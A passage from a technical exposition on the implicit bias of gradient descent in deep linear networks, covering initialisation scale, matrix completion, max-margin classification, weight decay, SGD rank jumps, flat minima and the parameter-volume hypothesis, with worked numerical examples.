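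How small α has to be also depends on how different the features are. With x₁ + 1.1x₂ = 5, the rich limit is (0, 4.55), but training from α = 0.01 ends near (1.30, 3.36). This solution's sum of absolute values is within 3% of the minimum, but it still uses both features heavily. Bringing x₁ below 0.01 would take an α of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁵.

A third layer nearly removes this difficulty. Woodworth and colleagues also solved the model xᵢ = uᵢᴺ − vᵢᴺ and found the same two limits at every depth N, but models with three or more layers approach the rich limit much faster as α shrinks. Their bounds require an exponentially small α for two layers in some problems, whereas a polynomially small α is enough for three or more. In the last example, three layers with α³ = 10⁻⁴ give x₁ ≈ 0.06, and x₁ falls below 0.01 at α³ ≈ 10⁻⁵. With two layers, x₁ doesn't fall below 0.01 until α² ≈ 3 × 10⁻²⁹.

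### The relative sizes of the initial weights

The shape of a start is the relative sizes of its weights. Suppose the weights for x₁ start at 2α and those for x₂ at α. In the lazy limit, the two-layer model then minimises x₁²/4 + x₂², the sum of squares with each xᵢ² divided by the square of its relative starting weight. For x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, this moves the solution from (1, 2), which is the result with equal starting weights, to (2.5, 1.25). In the rich limit, the solution remains (0, 2.5) for any shape with no zero weights.

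That independence holds only for two layers. With two layers and starting weights of size αc, a coefficient takes time proportional to log(1/αc) to become visible, and the constant c stops mattering as α shrinks. With three layers of roughly equal weights, the time is proportional to 1/αc, so doubling c halves it however small α is. This can change the result of training. By the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, if the three weights for x₁ start more than twice as large as those for x₂, the result approaches (5, 0) instead of (0, 2.5) as α goes to zero.

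Imbalance between layers can also make training lazy. Let xᵢ = gᵢhᵢ, where g is the first-layer weight and h is the second. If each pair (gᵢ, hᵢ) starts at (2, 0), the function again starts at zero, but training ends at exactly the solution in the table for α = 1. If each pair starts at (20, 0), x ends almost exactly at (1, 2), because g barely changes and the model is nearly linear in h. *On the Implicit Bias of Initialization Shape* (2021) shows that, in general, the sum of squares g² + h² controls the regime in a similar network, rather than the product gh. In its sparse regression experiments, balanced starts gave the best predictions.

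### Full matrices away from zero

According to Vardi's survey, a fully connected two-layer network with one output minimises the Euclidean norm as its starting weights approach zero, so the preference for a small sum of absolute values does not carry over directly to fully connected layers. On x₁ + 2x₂ = 5, the network returns (1, 2). Its product matrix is a single row, whose only singular value is the row's Euclidean norm. Every solution here has rank one, so a preference for low rank does not favour any of them.

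For larger matrices, the missing-entry problem with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?) shows the effect of the starting scale. Suppose both layers start at the same multiple of the identity, so that W starts at κI. Solving gradient flow numerically gives the following results.

| Starting κ | Final missing entry |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10.7 |

When the starting weights are large, the missing entry stays close to its initial value. Large weights can still give W = 0 at the start, for instance if the hidden units come in pairs whose contributions cancel. The missing entry then approaches 0 as the starting weights grow, the same value as when the entries of W are trained directly.

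Large layers with a zero product are necessarily unbalanced, since balanced layers have singular values that are roots of those of W. For an extreme case, let W₂ start at zero and W₁ at large weights. W₁ then hardly moves, and its columns f₁ and f₂ act as fixed features. The second row of W₂ learns only from the known bottom-left entry, so it ends along f₁, and the missing entry becomes

2(f₁·f₂)/‖f₁‖².

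The random orientation of the first layer determines the prediction. If the columns have equal length, the prediction is 0 when they are perpendicular and 1 when they are 60° apart.

Width has a similar effect. If each of two layers with k hidden units starts with random weights of standard deviation τ, the entries of W have size about τ²√k, because random signs partly cancel, while the squared length of the weights attached to each input or output is about τ²k. At k = 10,000 and τ = 0.02, these are 0.04 and 4, so the entries of W are small but the weights are large enough to make training partly lazy. For commuting measurements and very wide networks whose initial W shrinks to zero, Woodworth and colleagues proved that training minimises Q applied to the singular values of W, with ½τ²k in place of α². Small values of ½τ²k give the nuclear norm and large ones the Frobenius norm.

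Matrix completion measurements do not commute, but experiments suggested a similar transition for them. The lazy end of this transition is useless for completion, because minimising the Frobenius norm fills the missing entries with zeros. *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing* (2020) finds that, in general, starting points away from the origin produce no bias towards the hidden matrix. It also identifies the rank of the starting point as a separate influence. In one of its experiments, a low-rank start gave slightly better recovery than a high-rank one, which is plausible because gradient flow on UUᵀ cannot change the rank in finite time.

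### Starting at the identity

A residual layer adds its input to its output, so a linear one multiplies its input by I + M, where M usually starts small. The product of any number of such layers starts near the identity, with all its singular values near 1. In the growth law, the factor s^(2 − 2/N) equals 1 at s = 1 for every depth, so it starts out nearly the same in every direction. Any preference for large singular values can develop only as the values spread apart.

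The run from κ = 1 above used a residual start with M = 0 and came close to rank one. But this was largely due to the observed data, because a balanced start with a positive determinant cannot reach a missing entry below 4.

With rows (1, 0.1) and (0.1, ?), the same identity start already fits every observed entry except the two off-diagonal ones. The weights have to move only a short distance, and the missing entry ends at about 1.005. A rank-one matrix would need 0.01 there, which a small start would approach. Whether an identity start leads to low rank therefore depends on how far the data are from the identity.

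### When known entries share no row or column

Sometimes even a vanishing start gives no pull towards low rank. Take the symmetric model W = UUᵀ, and let the only known entries of a 2×2 matrix be the 1s on the diagonal. If u₁ and u₂ are the rows of U, the diagonal entries of W are their squared lengths and the hidden entry is u₁·u₂. For half the sum of squared errors, gradient flow gives

duᵢ/dt = −2(‖uᵢ‖² − 1)uᵢ.

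Each row keeps its direction while its length goes to 1, so the hidden entry ends at cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two rows at the start. Rows that start 60° apart give a hidden entry of 0.5 and singular values of 1.5 and 0.5. Multiplying U(0) by any positive number leaves the angle and the result unchanged. The final matrix has rank one only if the rows start exactly parallel or opposite.

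This is consistent with the nuclear norm theorem for commuting measurements. Every matrix with these diagonal entries has a nuclear norm of at least 2, and every positive semidefinite one has a nuclear norm of exactly 2. The theorem therefore holds here but does not determine the hidden entry.

An ordinary two-layer network behaves similarly. Each known diagonal entry depends on its own row of W₂ and its own column of W₁, so the two entries train separately, as the corners and the centre did in Bai and colleagues' disconnected 3×3 example. In that example, smaller starting weights made the solutions more symmetric, but the hidden entries did not settle on particular values.

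Bai and colleagues also tested recovery on random 10×10 rank-one matrices with 19 known entries. The error was small for two connected patterns and much larger for a disconnected one, but this difference comes partly from the data rather than gradient descent. In a rank-one matrix without zeros, each known entry fixes the product of one row factor and one column factor. Nineteen connected entries are just enough to link all 10 rows and 10 columns, so only one rank-one completion exists. With disconnected entries, infinitely many rank-one matrices fit, so no method that looks only for low rank could be sure of recovering the hidden one. The tests that measured the rank of the trained solution are better evidence about gradient descent, because rank-one fits existed in the disconnected cases and training did not find one.

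### What a third layer changes

With three layers, every entry of W depends on all the weights in the middle layer, so known entries can interact without sharing a row or column. *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion* (Shin and Yun, 2026) proves that this coupling occurs with probability one when the initial weights are drawn from a continuous distribution, such as a Gaussian.

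They then solved a family of problems that includes the two known 1s. Every layer starts with α on the diagonal and α/m off it, where m > 1. For m = 10, their equations give the following hidden entries:

| α | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.198 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.198 | 0.955 |
| 0.01 | 0.198 | 0.9999 |

In the two-layer model, the hidden entry is again the cosine of the angle between the starting rows. With three layers, it approaches 1 as α shrinks, and W approaches rank one.

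The growth law explains the difference. By symmetry, the singular vectors stay fixed and both singular values receive the same push throughout training. The ratio of the larger value to the smaller therefore stays at its starting value of about 1.5 with two layers, but increases with three.

If every layer starts at exactly αI, the off-diagonal entries stay at zero and training returns the identity matrix at every depth. The closer the starting weights are to diagonal, the smaller α must be to avoid this. For m = 1,000, three layers at α = 0.01 give a hidden entry of only about 0.29.

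Shin and Yun proved the result for equal, positive entries in blocks along the diagonal. For these starting weights, their proof settles a problem that Menon had listed as open. Their experiments found the same effect of depth with unequal and noisy diagonal entries and with random Gaussian starting weights. Earlier simulations in *Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion* (2022) gave similar results. When only the diagonal of a 20×20 matrix was known, even three-layer networks showed a strong bias towards low rank.

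Low rank still does not determine the prediction here, because any pair of hidden entries c and 1/c completes the diagonal 1s to a rank-one matrix. The symmetric starting weights lead to c = 1, but the observed entries fit any other nonzero c equally well.

### Starting from a trained network

Networks often continue training from weights learned on other data. Shin and Yun analysed a two-layer network that first learns the diagonal entries of a 2×2 matrix, both equal to 1. Its layers start at αI and both equal the identity at the end of this phase. In the second phase, training continues with the top-right entry also known. If that entry is 0.1 and the true matrix has rank one, the remaining entry must be 10. They prove that the network's prediction for it stays below zero throughout the second phase.

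The cause is lazy training. The network already fits two of the three entries, and its weights are large enough to fit the third with a small adjustment. Adding the third entry connects the data, but too late to change the structure the network has already learned. Shin and Yun's lower bound on the final stable rank (the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value) is 1 + exp(−0.8), or about 1.45, in this example. If the new entry were 0.5, the bound would be only 1.02, too weak to show that the final matrix is far from rank one.

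The paper's theorem for larger matrices requires the loss to be very small when the second phase begins. In the same 2×2 case, the network's prediction of the new entry must be off by less than about 0.06. The theorem therefore explains why a network changes little when its loss is already near zero, but it does not cover new data that differ substantially from the network's predictions.

Shin and Yun trained networks on 2,000 entries of a 100×100 matrix of rank 5, added 1,000 more, and compared continued training with training from scratch on all 3,000. Training first on the smaller set harmed two-layer networks most. Deeper networks had found lower-rank solutions in the first phase and lost little by continuing from them.

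*Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) had reported the opposite effect of depth: pre-training on a different matrix of higher rank harmed deeper networks more. It also found that the harm was greatest when few entries were known. Shin and Yun point out that the earlier experiments stopped after a fixed number of steps, while theirs continued until the loss fell below a threshold. Small singular values change especially slowly in deep networks, so a fixed limit could make a temporary delay look like a permanent loss. The stopping rule may not explain the whole disagreement, because the two studies also differ in how they measured the harm and in what the networks learned first.

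### The scales used in theory and in practice

A common rule for initialising a layer sets the variance of its weights to one over the number of inputs, which gives a standard deviation of 0.1 for a square layer of width 100. In their 2019 matrix completion experiments, Arora and colleagues used 0.001 at that width. Bai and colleagues used a standard deviation as small as 10⁻⁸ (a variance of 10⁻¹⁶) for their 4×4 example, where the common rule would give 0.5.

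The common rule also makes τ²k equal to 1 at every width, which puts a two-layer network in the transition between the lazy and rich regimes when the data are of ordinary size. Consistent with this, Woodworth and colleagues found in experiments on nonlinear networks that standard initialisations were right at the edge of the lazy regime, which they regard as a sensible compromise between good predictions and easy training.

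Balance is no more realistic. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) says there is no reason to expect it under practical initialisation. With wide square layers and the common initialisation rule, the eigenvalues of W₂ᵀW₂ and of W₁W₁ᵀ each range from about 0 to 4. The two matrices are independent and random, so their difference is about as large as the matrices themselves. Starting with weights a hundredth of the usual size would shrink this difference by a factor of 10,000.

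With three or more layers, the rich regime occurs at initialisation scales closer to ordinary ones, as the diagonal examples show. But no counterpart of Q is known for full matrices with non-commuting measurements at the intermediate scales where standard training begins.

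## Biases that do not need a small start

Training usually begins outside the regions where the results for small starting weights hold. Classification losses, weight decay, noisy gradients and large steps can still bias training towards particular solutions from a much wider range of starting weights.

### Classification and the widest margin

In regression, training stops once the model fits the data, so the final weights depend partly on the starting weights. In classification, the weights keep changing even after the model classifies every example correctly. Suppose each input xᵢ has a label yᵢ of 1 or −1, and the model predicts the sign of w·x. The exponential loss on one example is exp(−yᵢ w·xᵢ), and the logistic loss is almost identical once the model classifies the example well. The data are linearly separable if some w classifies every example correctly. Doubling such a w lowers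 the loss, so no finite w minimises it, and the weights grow without bound while only their direction can converge.

The margin of a classifier is the distance from its decision boundary to the nearest training example. As w grows, the nearest examples dominate the gradient because the loss on the others is exponentially smaller. In a single-layer model, the direction of w therefore converges to that of the classifier with the widest margin, wherever training begins.

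With one training example, (1, 2), labelled 1, the widest-margin direction is (1, 2). Training from (1, 0) adds multiples of (1, 2), so the part of the starting point perpendicular to (1, 2), which is (0.8, −0.4), never changes, as in regression. But the part of w along (1, 2) keeps growing here, so the perpendicular part has less and less effect on the direction of w. The angle between w and (1, 2) is 23° when the loss is 0.01 and 5° when it is 10⁻¹⁰. Convergence is slow because w grows only with the logarithm of 1/loss.

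Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks*, showed that fully connected linear networks with one output have the same limit at every depth. They assumed that the loss goes to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. Ji and Telgarsky (2018), in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks*, proved that the loss does go to zero under gradient flow, and that three things happen to the layers:

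- The norm of every layer goes to infinity.
- Each layer, divided by its norm, approaches a matrix of rank one.
- The leading output direction of each layer lines up with the leading input direction of the next.

The proof uses the conservation law behind balance: Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ stays constant during training. With one output, the last layer is a single row, so it has rank one. Working backwards from there, the conserved differences limit how much of any layer can lie outside its leading singular direction:

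‖Wₖ‖² − σ₁(Wₖ)² ≤ D,

where ‖Wₖ‖ is the Frobenius norm, σ₁ is the largest singular value and D depends only on the starting weights. If D is 100, a layer whose squared norm has reached 10,000 has at least 99% of it in one direction. The start can therefore be large and unbalanced, because growth makes any fixed imbalance negligible. For the logistic and exponential losses, Ji and Telgarsky then proved convergence to the widest margin for almost all separable data sets whose nearest examples span the same space as the whole data set.

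This low rank is a property of the layers, not of the function they compute. With one output, the product matrix is a single row, so it has rank one regardless of training. The function approaches the same classifier at any depth, the one a single-layer model would find.

The theorem also requires a starting point with a nonzero gradient and a loss no higher than that of the zero function. Ji and Telgarsky give a counterexample with two opposite layers. In the two-weight network with loss exp(−vw), training from (1, −1) shrinks both weights towards the origin, and the loss falls from about 2.72 to 1 and no further. Since the loss is convex in W, W and −W cannot both have a lower loss than the zero matrix. If the random weights are symmetric about zero, at most half of all starts therefore meet the condition, whatever the scale of the weights. Other starts may still succeed. For example, from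 (2, −0.1), the second weight passes through zero and the network learns the right label.

The results extend to ordinary gradient descent with logistic loss if the steps shrink as the weights grow. The total error from taking finite steps then stays bounded, so it becomes negligible relative to the growing weights.

### The same example and three classifiers

A linear convolutional network replaces most of its weight matrices with filters, which slide along the input and take the same weighted sum at every position. Gunasekar and colleagues studied networks with filters as long as the input, which wrap around at its ends, followed by one fully connected layer. Both these networks and fully connected linear networks can represent every linear classifier, but training leads the two kinds to different classifiers.

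The Fourier transform, which rewrites w as a sum of waves, turns convolution into multiplication at each frequency, so the coefficient of each frequency is the product of its own chain of weights, much as in a diagonal network. Let ŵₖ be the coefficient of frequency k. For L layers, the limit is a stationary point of the problem of minimising the sum of |ŵₖ|^(2/L) over all frequencies, subject to yᵢ w·xᵢ ≥ 1 for every example. With two layers, this is the sum of absolute values, which favours classifiers that use few frequencies. Greater depth strengthens this preference, but the problem is then no longer convex, so a stationary point need not be the best solution.

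For inputs of length two, the two frequencies correspond to the sum and the difference of the entries. The example (1, 2) has a sum of 3 and a difference of −1, so the lowest-penalty way to classify it uses the sum alone.

| Network | Limiting direction of w | Prediction for (2, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, any depth | (1, 2) | On the boundary |
| Diagonal, two layers | (0, 1) | Negative |
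| Convolutional, two layers | (1, 1) | Positive |

The same algorithm, loss and data thus give three different classifiers, so the bias depends on both gradient descent and the architecture. The convolutional theorem assumes that the loss goes to zero and that several quantities converge in direction. Practical networks also use shorter filters, which can change the bias.

### How slowly the limit arrives

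A limit that does not depend on the start is useful only if training gets close to it. In *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification*, Moroshko, Woodworth and colleagues (2020) studied how small the loss must become before this happens. They trained the diagonal network from the previous section with the exponential loss, starting every weight at α.

For L layers and large α, the outcome depends on how log(1/loss) compares with αᴸ. While log(1/loss) is much smaller than αᴸ, training is lazy and the classifier has nearly the widest Euclidean margin. Once the two are comparable, the classifier minimises the intermediate function Q from regression, subject to the margin constraints. When log(1/loss) is much larger, the classifier minimises the sum of absolute values. The last two results require that the nearest training examples stay the same during training.

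With the single example (1, 2), the whole path has an exact formula. When the loss reaches ε, w equals the solution that regression would find from the same start with target log(1/ε). The table shows the ratio w₁/w₂ for two layers. This ratio is 0.5 in the lazy limit and 0 in the rich limit.

| α | Loss 0.01 | Loss 10⁻¹⁰ | Loss 10⁻¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
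| 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

At any loss that training normally reaches, the result depends far more on α than on the loss. If αᴸ = 1, the loss must fall to about 10⁻³⁵⁴ to bring the ratio down to 0.05 with two layers, but only to about 10⁻⁶⁹ with three.

Moroshko and colleagues found similar numbers in simulations with three training examples in three dimensions. With two layers and α = 1, getting close to the limit required a loss of about 10⁻⁴³⁴, which is too small for double precision to represent. With α = 100, it would have required a loss with about four million zeros after the decimal point. To approach such values, they divided each gradient by the current loss. Ordinary gradient descent is far slower. In the single-layer example above, the loss at time t is about 1/(5t), so reaching even 10⁻¹⁰ takes about two billion units of time.

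Smaller initial weights bring training closer to the limit, but training then stays longer near the saddle at the origin. The path can also be less regular than the theorems imply. The simulated path left the predicted one when the nearest examples changed during training, and some three-layer runs from small starts ended at a local minimum.

Both descriptions of classification are therefore correct, but in different limits. If training runs infinitely long from any fixed initialisation, the initialisation scale does not affect which function training minimises. But training that stops at any fixed loss stays lazy if the initialisation is large enough. In practice, the loss at which training stops matters as much as the initialisation scale.

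### Weight decay as a penalty on singular values

Weight decay adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, which makes it explicit regularisation. Its effect on the product matrix still depends on depth.

Suppose two weights must have the product 4. The choice (4, 1) costs 16 + 1 = 17, and (2, 2) costs 8. In general,

v² + w² = (v − w)² + 2vw,

so two weights with a positive product s cost at least 2s, and they reach this minimum when they are equal. The smallest cost of L weights with product s is L·s^(2/L), again when all of them are equal.

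The same holds for matrices, with one term for each singular value:

smallest sum of squared weights = L · Σ σᵢ^(2/L).

For two layers, the lower bound follows from the inequality ‖W₂W₁‖ₙ ≤ ‖W₂‖·‖W₁‖, where ‖·‖ₙ is the nuclear norm and ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm. The right-hand side is at most half the sum of the squared norms. Balanced layers attain the minimum at every depth, because each has singular values σᵢ^(1/L).

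Wang and Jacot (2024), in *Implicit Bias of SGD in L2-Regularized Linear DNNs*, use this identity to turn weight decay into a penalty on W. Minimising the regularised loss over the weights gives the same matrix as minimising ℓ(W) + λL Σ σᵢ^(2/L) over all matrices. The sum is the Schatten-2/L quasi-norm raised to the power 2/L. The penalty is the nuclear norm for two layers, and it favours low rank more strongly as depth increases:

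| Depth | Cost of singular values 1 and 1 | Cost of singular values 2 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.76 |
| 4 | 8 | 5.66 |

Weight decay can change the value a network predicts for the missing entry of the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?). As the weight decay strength λ goes to zero, the best regularised solution approaches the exact fit with the smallest penalty, whose missing entry is 1 for two layers and 4 for three or four layers. Training the two-layer network without weight decay from a vanishingly small initialisation gives 4. Adding a little weight decay to this network therefore changes the eventual answer from the lowest-rank solution to the one with the smallest nuclear norm.

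*Representation Costs in Data Science* (2026) describes how the same penalty on the weights favours sparse frequencies in a convolutional network and sparse coefficients in a diagonal one. Classification can produce these penalties without weight decay. Moroshko and colleagues explain that if the exponential loss goes to zero, the weights approach the direction of a stationary point of the problem of minimising their norm while giving every example a margin of at least 1. For a fully connected network with several outputs, this gives a Schatten-2/L preference and possibly a low-rank product matrix. But the guarantee covers only stationary points, and only in the limit of vanishing loss.

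### Balance without a balanced start

Weight decay also removes imbalance between the layers. Under gradient flow, the gradient of the data loss leaves W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ unchanged, while the penalty shrinks both terms at the rate 4λ, so the difference at time t is its starting value times exp(−4λt).

Lindsey and Menon (2025), in *Regularization Implies Balancedness in the Deep Linear Network*, proved more generally that among all the ways of writing a full-rank matrix W as a product of L square layers, those with the smallest sum of squared weights are exactly the balanced ones. They also studied a flow that reduces the sum of squares while keeping W fixed, and found that every imbalance decays exponentially at the same rate.

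Weight decay reduces imbalance, but usually too slowly to make the growth law, which assumes balance, valid from any start. The two-weight network that starts at (2, 0) fits its data to within 0.001 in two units of time, but with λ = 0.001 its imbalance takes about 170 units to halve. The weights first get near (2.06, 0.49) and only then move along the curve vw ≈ 1 towards (1, 1). This is the reverse of the idealised picture Lindsey and Menon describe, in which fast regularisation balances the weights first and learning follows.

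Their theorem also compares only weight settings that compute the same W. Balance alone therefore does not favour one prediction over another.

### Local minima at greater depth

For two sufficiently wide layers, every local minimum of the regularised loss is global. According to Wang and Jacot, deeper networks can have several local minima with different ranks, and the origin is always one of them.

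Three equal weights w show why. If their product has to reach 1 and the data loss is ½(1 − w³)², gradient flow gives

dw/dt = w²(1 − w³) − 2λw.

With three layers, the gradient of the data loss near zero is proportional to w² and the decay is proportional to w, so the decay is larger. Weights that start below about 0.02 shrink to zero when λ = 0.01, and the network learns nothing. With two layers, both terms are proportional to w, and the weights can grow from any positive start if λ is below ½. Weight decay therefore sets a lower limit on the starting scale of networks with more than two layers, so their initial weights cannot be taken to zero while λ is held fixed.

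Wang and Jacot prove that gradient descent avoids solutions of too low a rank if the weight decay λ and the step size are small enough and training without weight decay would fit the data. Solutions of too high a rank are harder to avoid. Their test problem is to complete the 2×2 matrix with rows (1, ?) and (ε, 1), which has rank one when the missing entry is 1/ε. Weight decay creates one local minimum near the rank-one solution and another of rank two, where the missing entry is small.

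The rank-two solution can even have a lower regularised objective. For ε = 0.25 and three layers, the sum of σᵢ^(2/3) is 2.62 for the rank-one completion, where the missing entry is 4, and 1.98 when the missing entry is about 0.5. An optimiser that found the global minimum for small λ would therefore return a rank-two matrix.

### One-way jumps between ranks

Stochastic gradient descent can move from such a solution to one of lower rank. In Wang and Jacot's setting, each step draws one observed entry at random, with replacement, and uses only the error on that entry. An exact fit has no error on any entry, so without weight decay the sampling noise disappears there. Weight decay leaves small errors, so training never stops completely.

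Their theorem concerns matrix completion with at least three layers and hidden layers wide enough not to limit the rank. For each rank r, it defines a region Bᵣ of weight settings that satisfy three conditions:

- The layers are nearly balanced: for neighbouring layers, the squared Frobenius norm of Wₖ₊₁ᵀWₖ₊₁ − WₖWₖᵀ is at most ε₁.
- Every layer has approximate rank at most r + ε₂.
- The squared Frobenius norm of every layer is at most C.

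The approximate rank of a layer is the sum of a score for each of its squared singular values x. One possible score is x(2α − x)/α² for x up to a threshold α, and 1 above it. With α = 0.01, a layer whose squared singular values are 2 and 0.0001 has an approximate rank of about 1.02, so it counts as nearly rank one.

The theorem shows that if C is large enough and ε₁, ε₂, α and the learning rate η are small enough, training never leaves Bᵣ once it enters, and for r ≥ 1, training from any weights eventually enters Bᵣ with probability one.

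Training cannot leave for the same reason that the origin is a local minimum. In a nearly balanced network with L ≥ 3 layers, the data gradient changes a small singular value w of a layer at a rate proportional to w^(L−1), while weight decay shrinks it at a rate proportional to w. Once w is small enough, the decay is larger than the data gradient, whichever entry the next step uses.

Reaching low rank depends on an unusually long run of draws that all fall in the same r rows of the matrix. The other rows of the last layer then receive no gradient, so weight decay shrinks them almost to zero, and what remains has rank r or less.

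Here the noise acts mostly along directions that keep or lower the rank. Many analyses replace it with random movement of equal strength in every direction, which would allow jumps both up and down in rank. Wang and Jacot conclude that this approximation misses the effect. A jump can also lead to a solution with a higher regularised loss, so the loss does not determine where training settles in the long run.

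### How long a jump takes

The theorem guarantees a jump within about T = 1/(λη) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, with probability at least (r/d)ᵀ, where d is the smaller dimension of the matrix. For a 2×2 matrix with r = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, ignoring constants, T is 50 and the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵. With λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02, T is 50,000 and the bound is about 10⁻¹⁵⁰⁰⁰. These figures are only illustrative, because the proof requires much smaller learning rates, which would lower the bound further. Wang and Jacot say that the average wait can easily be "absurdly large".

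Jumps came much sooner in their experiments, which used the 2×2 problem, hidden layers of width 100 and large values of both λ and η. With three layers, ε = 0.25, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the matrix dropped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. Such strong decay and noise prevent a good fit, so at various times they copied the network and trained the copies with λ = 0.001 and η = 0.02. The copies predicted the missing entry badly if made before the jump and well if made after it.

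Deeper networks were more likely to jump. At ε = 0.1, none of the five three-layer networks jumped in the first 5,000 steps, but all five four-layer networks did, at different times. The theorem's bounds suggest the opposite trend, since they require much smaller learning rates at greater depth. Wang and Jacot think tighter bounds would remove the disagreement.

These experiments do not isolate the effect of noise, because the high-noise phase also had much stronger weight decay. The varied timing of the jumps suggests that chance matters, but testing the role of noise would require full-batch runs with the same λ. Wang and Jacot had difficulty choosing settings in which gradient descent failed and stochastic gradient descent succeeded within a reasonable time.

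The result is also limited as an account of ordinary training in two other ways. Most training code shuffles the data and uses each example once per pass, so a long run of draws from the same few rows may be impossible. The region B₁ also traps training, so if training continues forever, it ends up with rank one or less even when fitting the data requires a higher rank. The process doesn't stop at the correct rank, so someone has to reduce the noise at the right moment.

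### Large steps and flat minima

Large steps can make gradient descent favour some solutions over others, even without randomness. The sharpness of a minimum is its curvature in the steepest direction, which is the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. Near a minimum, gradient descent with step size η is stable only if the sharpness is below 2/η.

In the two-weight network with loss ½(1 − vw)², an exact fit has sharpness v² + w². This is 2 at (1, 1) and about 4.47 at (2.06, 0.49), where gradient flow from (2, 0) ends. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.6 can settle only where the sharpness is at most 3.33, which rules out the second point. Starting from (2, 0), it overshoots several times and ends near (1.03, 0.97). The imbalance shrinks quickly when the steps and errors are both large, as follows from the earlier formula for finite steps.

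Marion and Chizat (2024), in *Deep linear networks for regression are implicitly regularized towards flat minima*, generalised this calculation to regression with one output. If w* is the smallest best-fitting vector, every minimum of an L-layer network has a sharpness of at least

2La·‖w*‖^(2 − 2/L),

where a is the mean squared size of the inputs along the direction of w*. (Their loss is the mean squared error without the factor ½.) Sharpness has no upper limit, because doubling one layer and halving another, over and over, makes it as large as one likes. But no minimum is flatter than this bound, which grows with depth. The largest workable step size is therefore about 1/(La·‖w*‖^(2 − 2/L)), or roughly 0.1 for ten layers if a and ‖w*‖ are both 1.

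Their experiments matched this threshold. Below it, training succeeded across a wide range of starting scales, even when the initial sharpness was well above 2/η. After small starts, the final sharpness was close to the minimum regardless of step size. It was higher after larger starts, but levelled off at 2/η. Large steps therefore limit the final sharpness when the start would otherwise lead to a sharp solution.

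The theorems about where training ends concern gradient flow, which has no finite steps. For a small random start, the final sharpness is at most 4κ times the lowest possible value, where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the inputs' covariance matrix. The conditions are strict. With ten layers, the Frobenius norm of every layer must start below 0.002. Marion and Chizat proved a similar bound for residual starts. The evidence that training with large steps from a large start reaches flat minima comes from the experiments and from earlier work on training near the stability limit.

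These bounds on trained networks apply to data that determine a unique best linear function. Every minimum then makes the same predictions, so a bias towards flat minima affects only the weights. Marion and Chizat point out that they therefore make no claim about generalisation.

When data are missing, flatness can select the function too, but it need not favour low rank. Suppose we again fit the two-layer network to the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?), but measure flatness by the sum of all the curvatures instead of the largest one. At an exact fit, this sum adds the squared lengths of the corresponding row of W₂ and column of W₁ for each known entry. The matrix's first row and first column each contain two known entries, so the first row of W₂ and the first column of W₁ are counted twice. Minimising the sum is then equivalent to minimising the nuclear norm of the matrix with rows (2,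 2√2) and (2√2, ?), which is smallest when the missing entry is 2. The flattest fit by this measure therefore has rank two, and its missing entry lies between the 1 that two-layer weight decay favours and the 4 that a vanishingly small start produces.

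## Is it gradient descent or the volume of parameter space?

The mechanisms so far all concern how training moves the weights. A rival explanation is that training hardly matters, and that a deep linear network computes a simple map because more weight settings compute simple maps than complicated ones. If so, any procedure that finds an exact fit and has no strong bias of its own would usually find a simple map.

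Two weights are enough to show the idea. Draw v and w independently and uniformly between −1 and 1. Their product lies within 0.01 of 0 about 5.6% of the time, but within 0.01 of 0.5 only about 0.7% of the time. One small weight makes the product small, whereas a product near 0.5 needs both weights to be large. Adding more weights to the product strengthens the imbalance:

| Weights in the product | Within 0.01 of 0 | Within 0.01 of 0.5 |
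|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.24% |
| 4 | 32% | 0.06% |

But if only a product of 0.5 fits the data, every draw that fits computes that product, however rare such draws are. Volume can affect predictions only where the data don't determine them. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) defines the volume hypothesis as the claim that, among the weight settings that fit the training data, those that predict well occupy much more volume than those that predict badly. Volume here means probability under a fixed distribution over the weights, called the prior, so the hypothesis can be true for one prior and false for another.

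### Random products lose rank with depth

The two-weight example favours small products, which is not the same as favouring low rank. Huh, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) conjectured in *The Low-Rank Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks* that deeper networks devote a greater share of their parameter space to maps that give the data a representation of low effective rank. They drew 4,096 random networks at each of several depths from 1 to 16, with layers of width 32. For each network, they measured the effective rank of the matrix of similarities between its representations of 256 random inputs. In both linear and nonlinear networks, the whole distribution of effective ranks shifted lower as depth increased, whether the weights were drawn from a normal or a uniform distribution.

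Multiplying many random layers tends to give a matrix close to low rank because each layer stretches some directions more than others, and these differences multiply. For 2×2 layers with independent Gaussian entries, an exact calculation of the long-run rate shows that each extra layer typically halves the ratio of the product's smaller singular value to its larger one. After 20 layers the ratio is typically around one in a million. Wider layers stretch different directions more evenly, and at width 100 it takes about 140 layers to halve the ratio of the second singular value to the first. Whether random weights give a product close to low rank therefore depends on depth relative to width.

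Huh and colleagues acknowledge that random sampling may never find the weights that gradient descent finds. Their random draws also ignored the training data, whereas the volume hypothesis concerns only draws that fit it. When Huh and colleagues measured networks after gradient descent had fitted the data, deeper ones again had lower effective rank. That result is compatible with both explanations, which they regard as complementary.

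### Volume measured by the movement of weights

*Deep Linear Networks for Matrix Completion*, by Cohen, Menon and Veraszto, proposes that gradient flow from a small initialisation is biased towards regions of high state space volume. This volume is in the space of product matrices, but the metric used to measure it comes from the layers.

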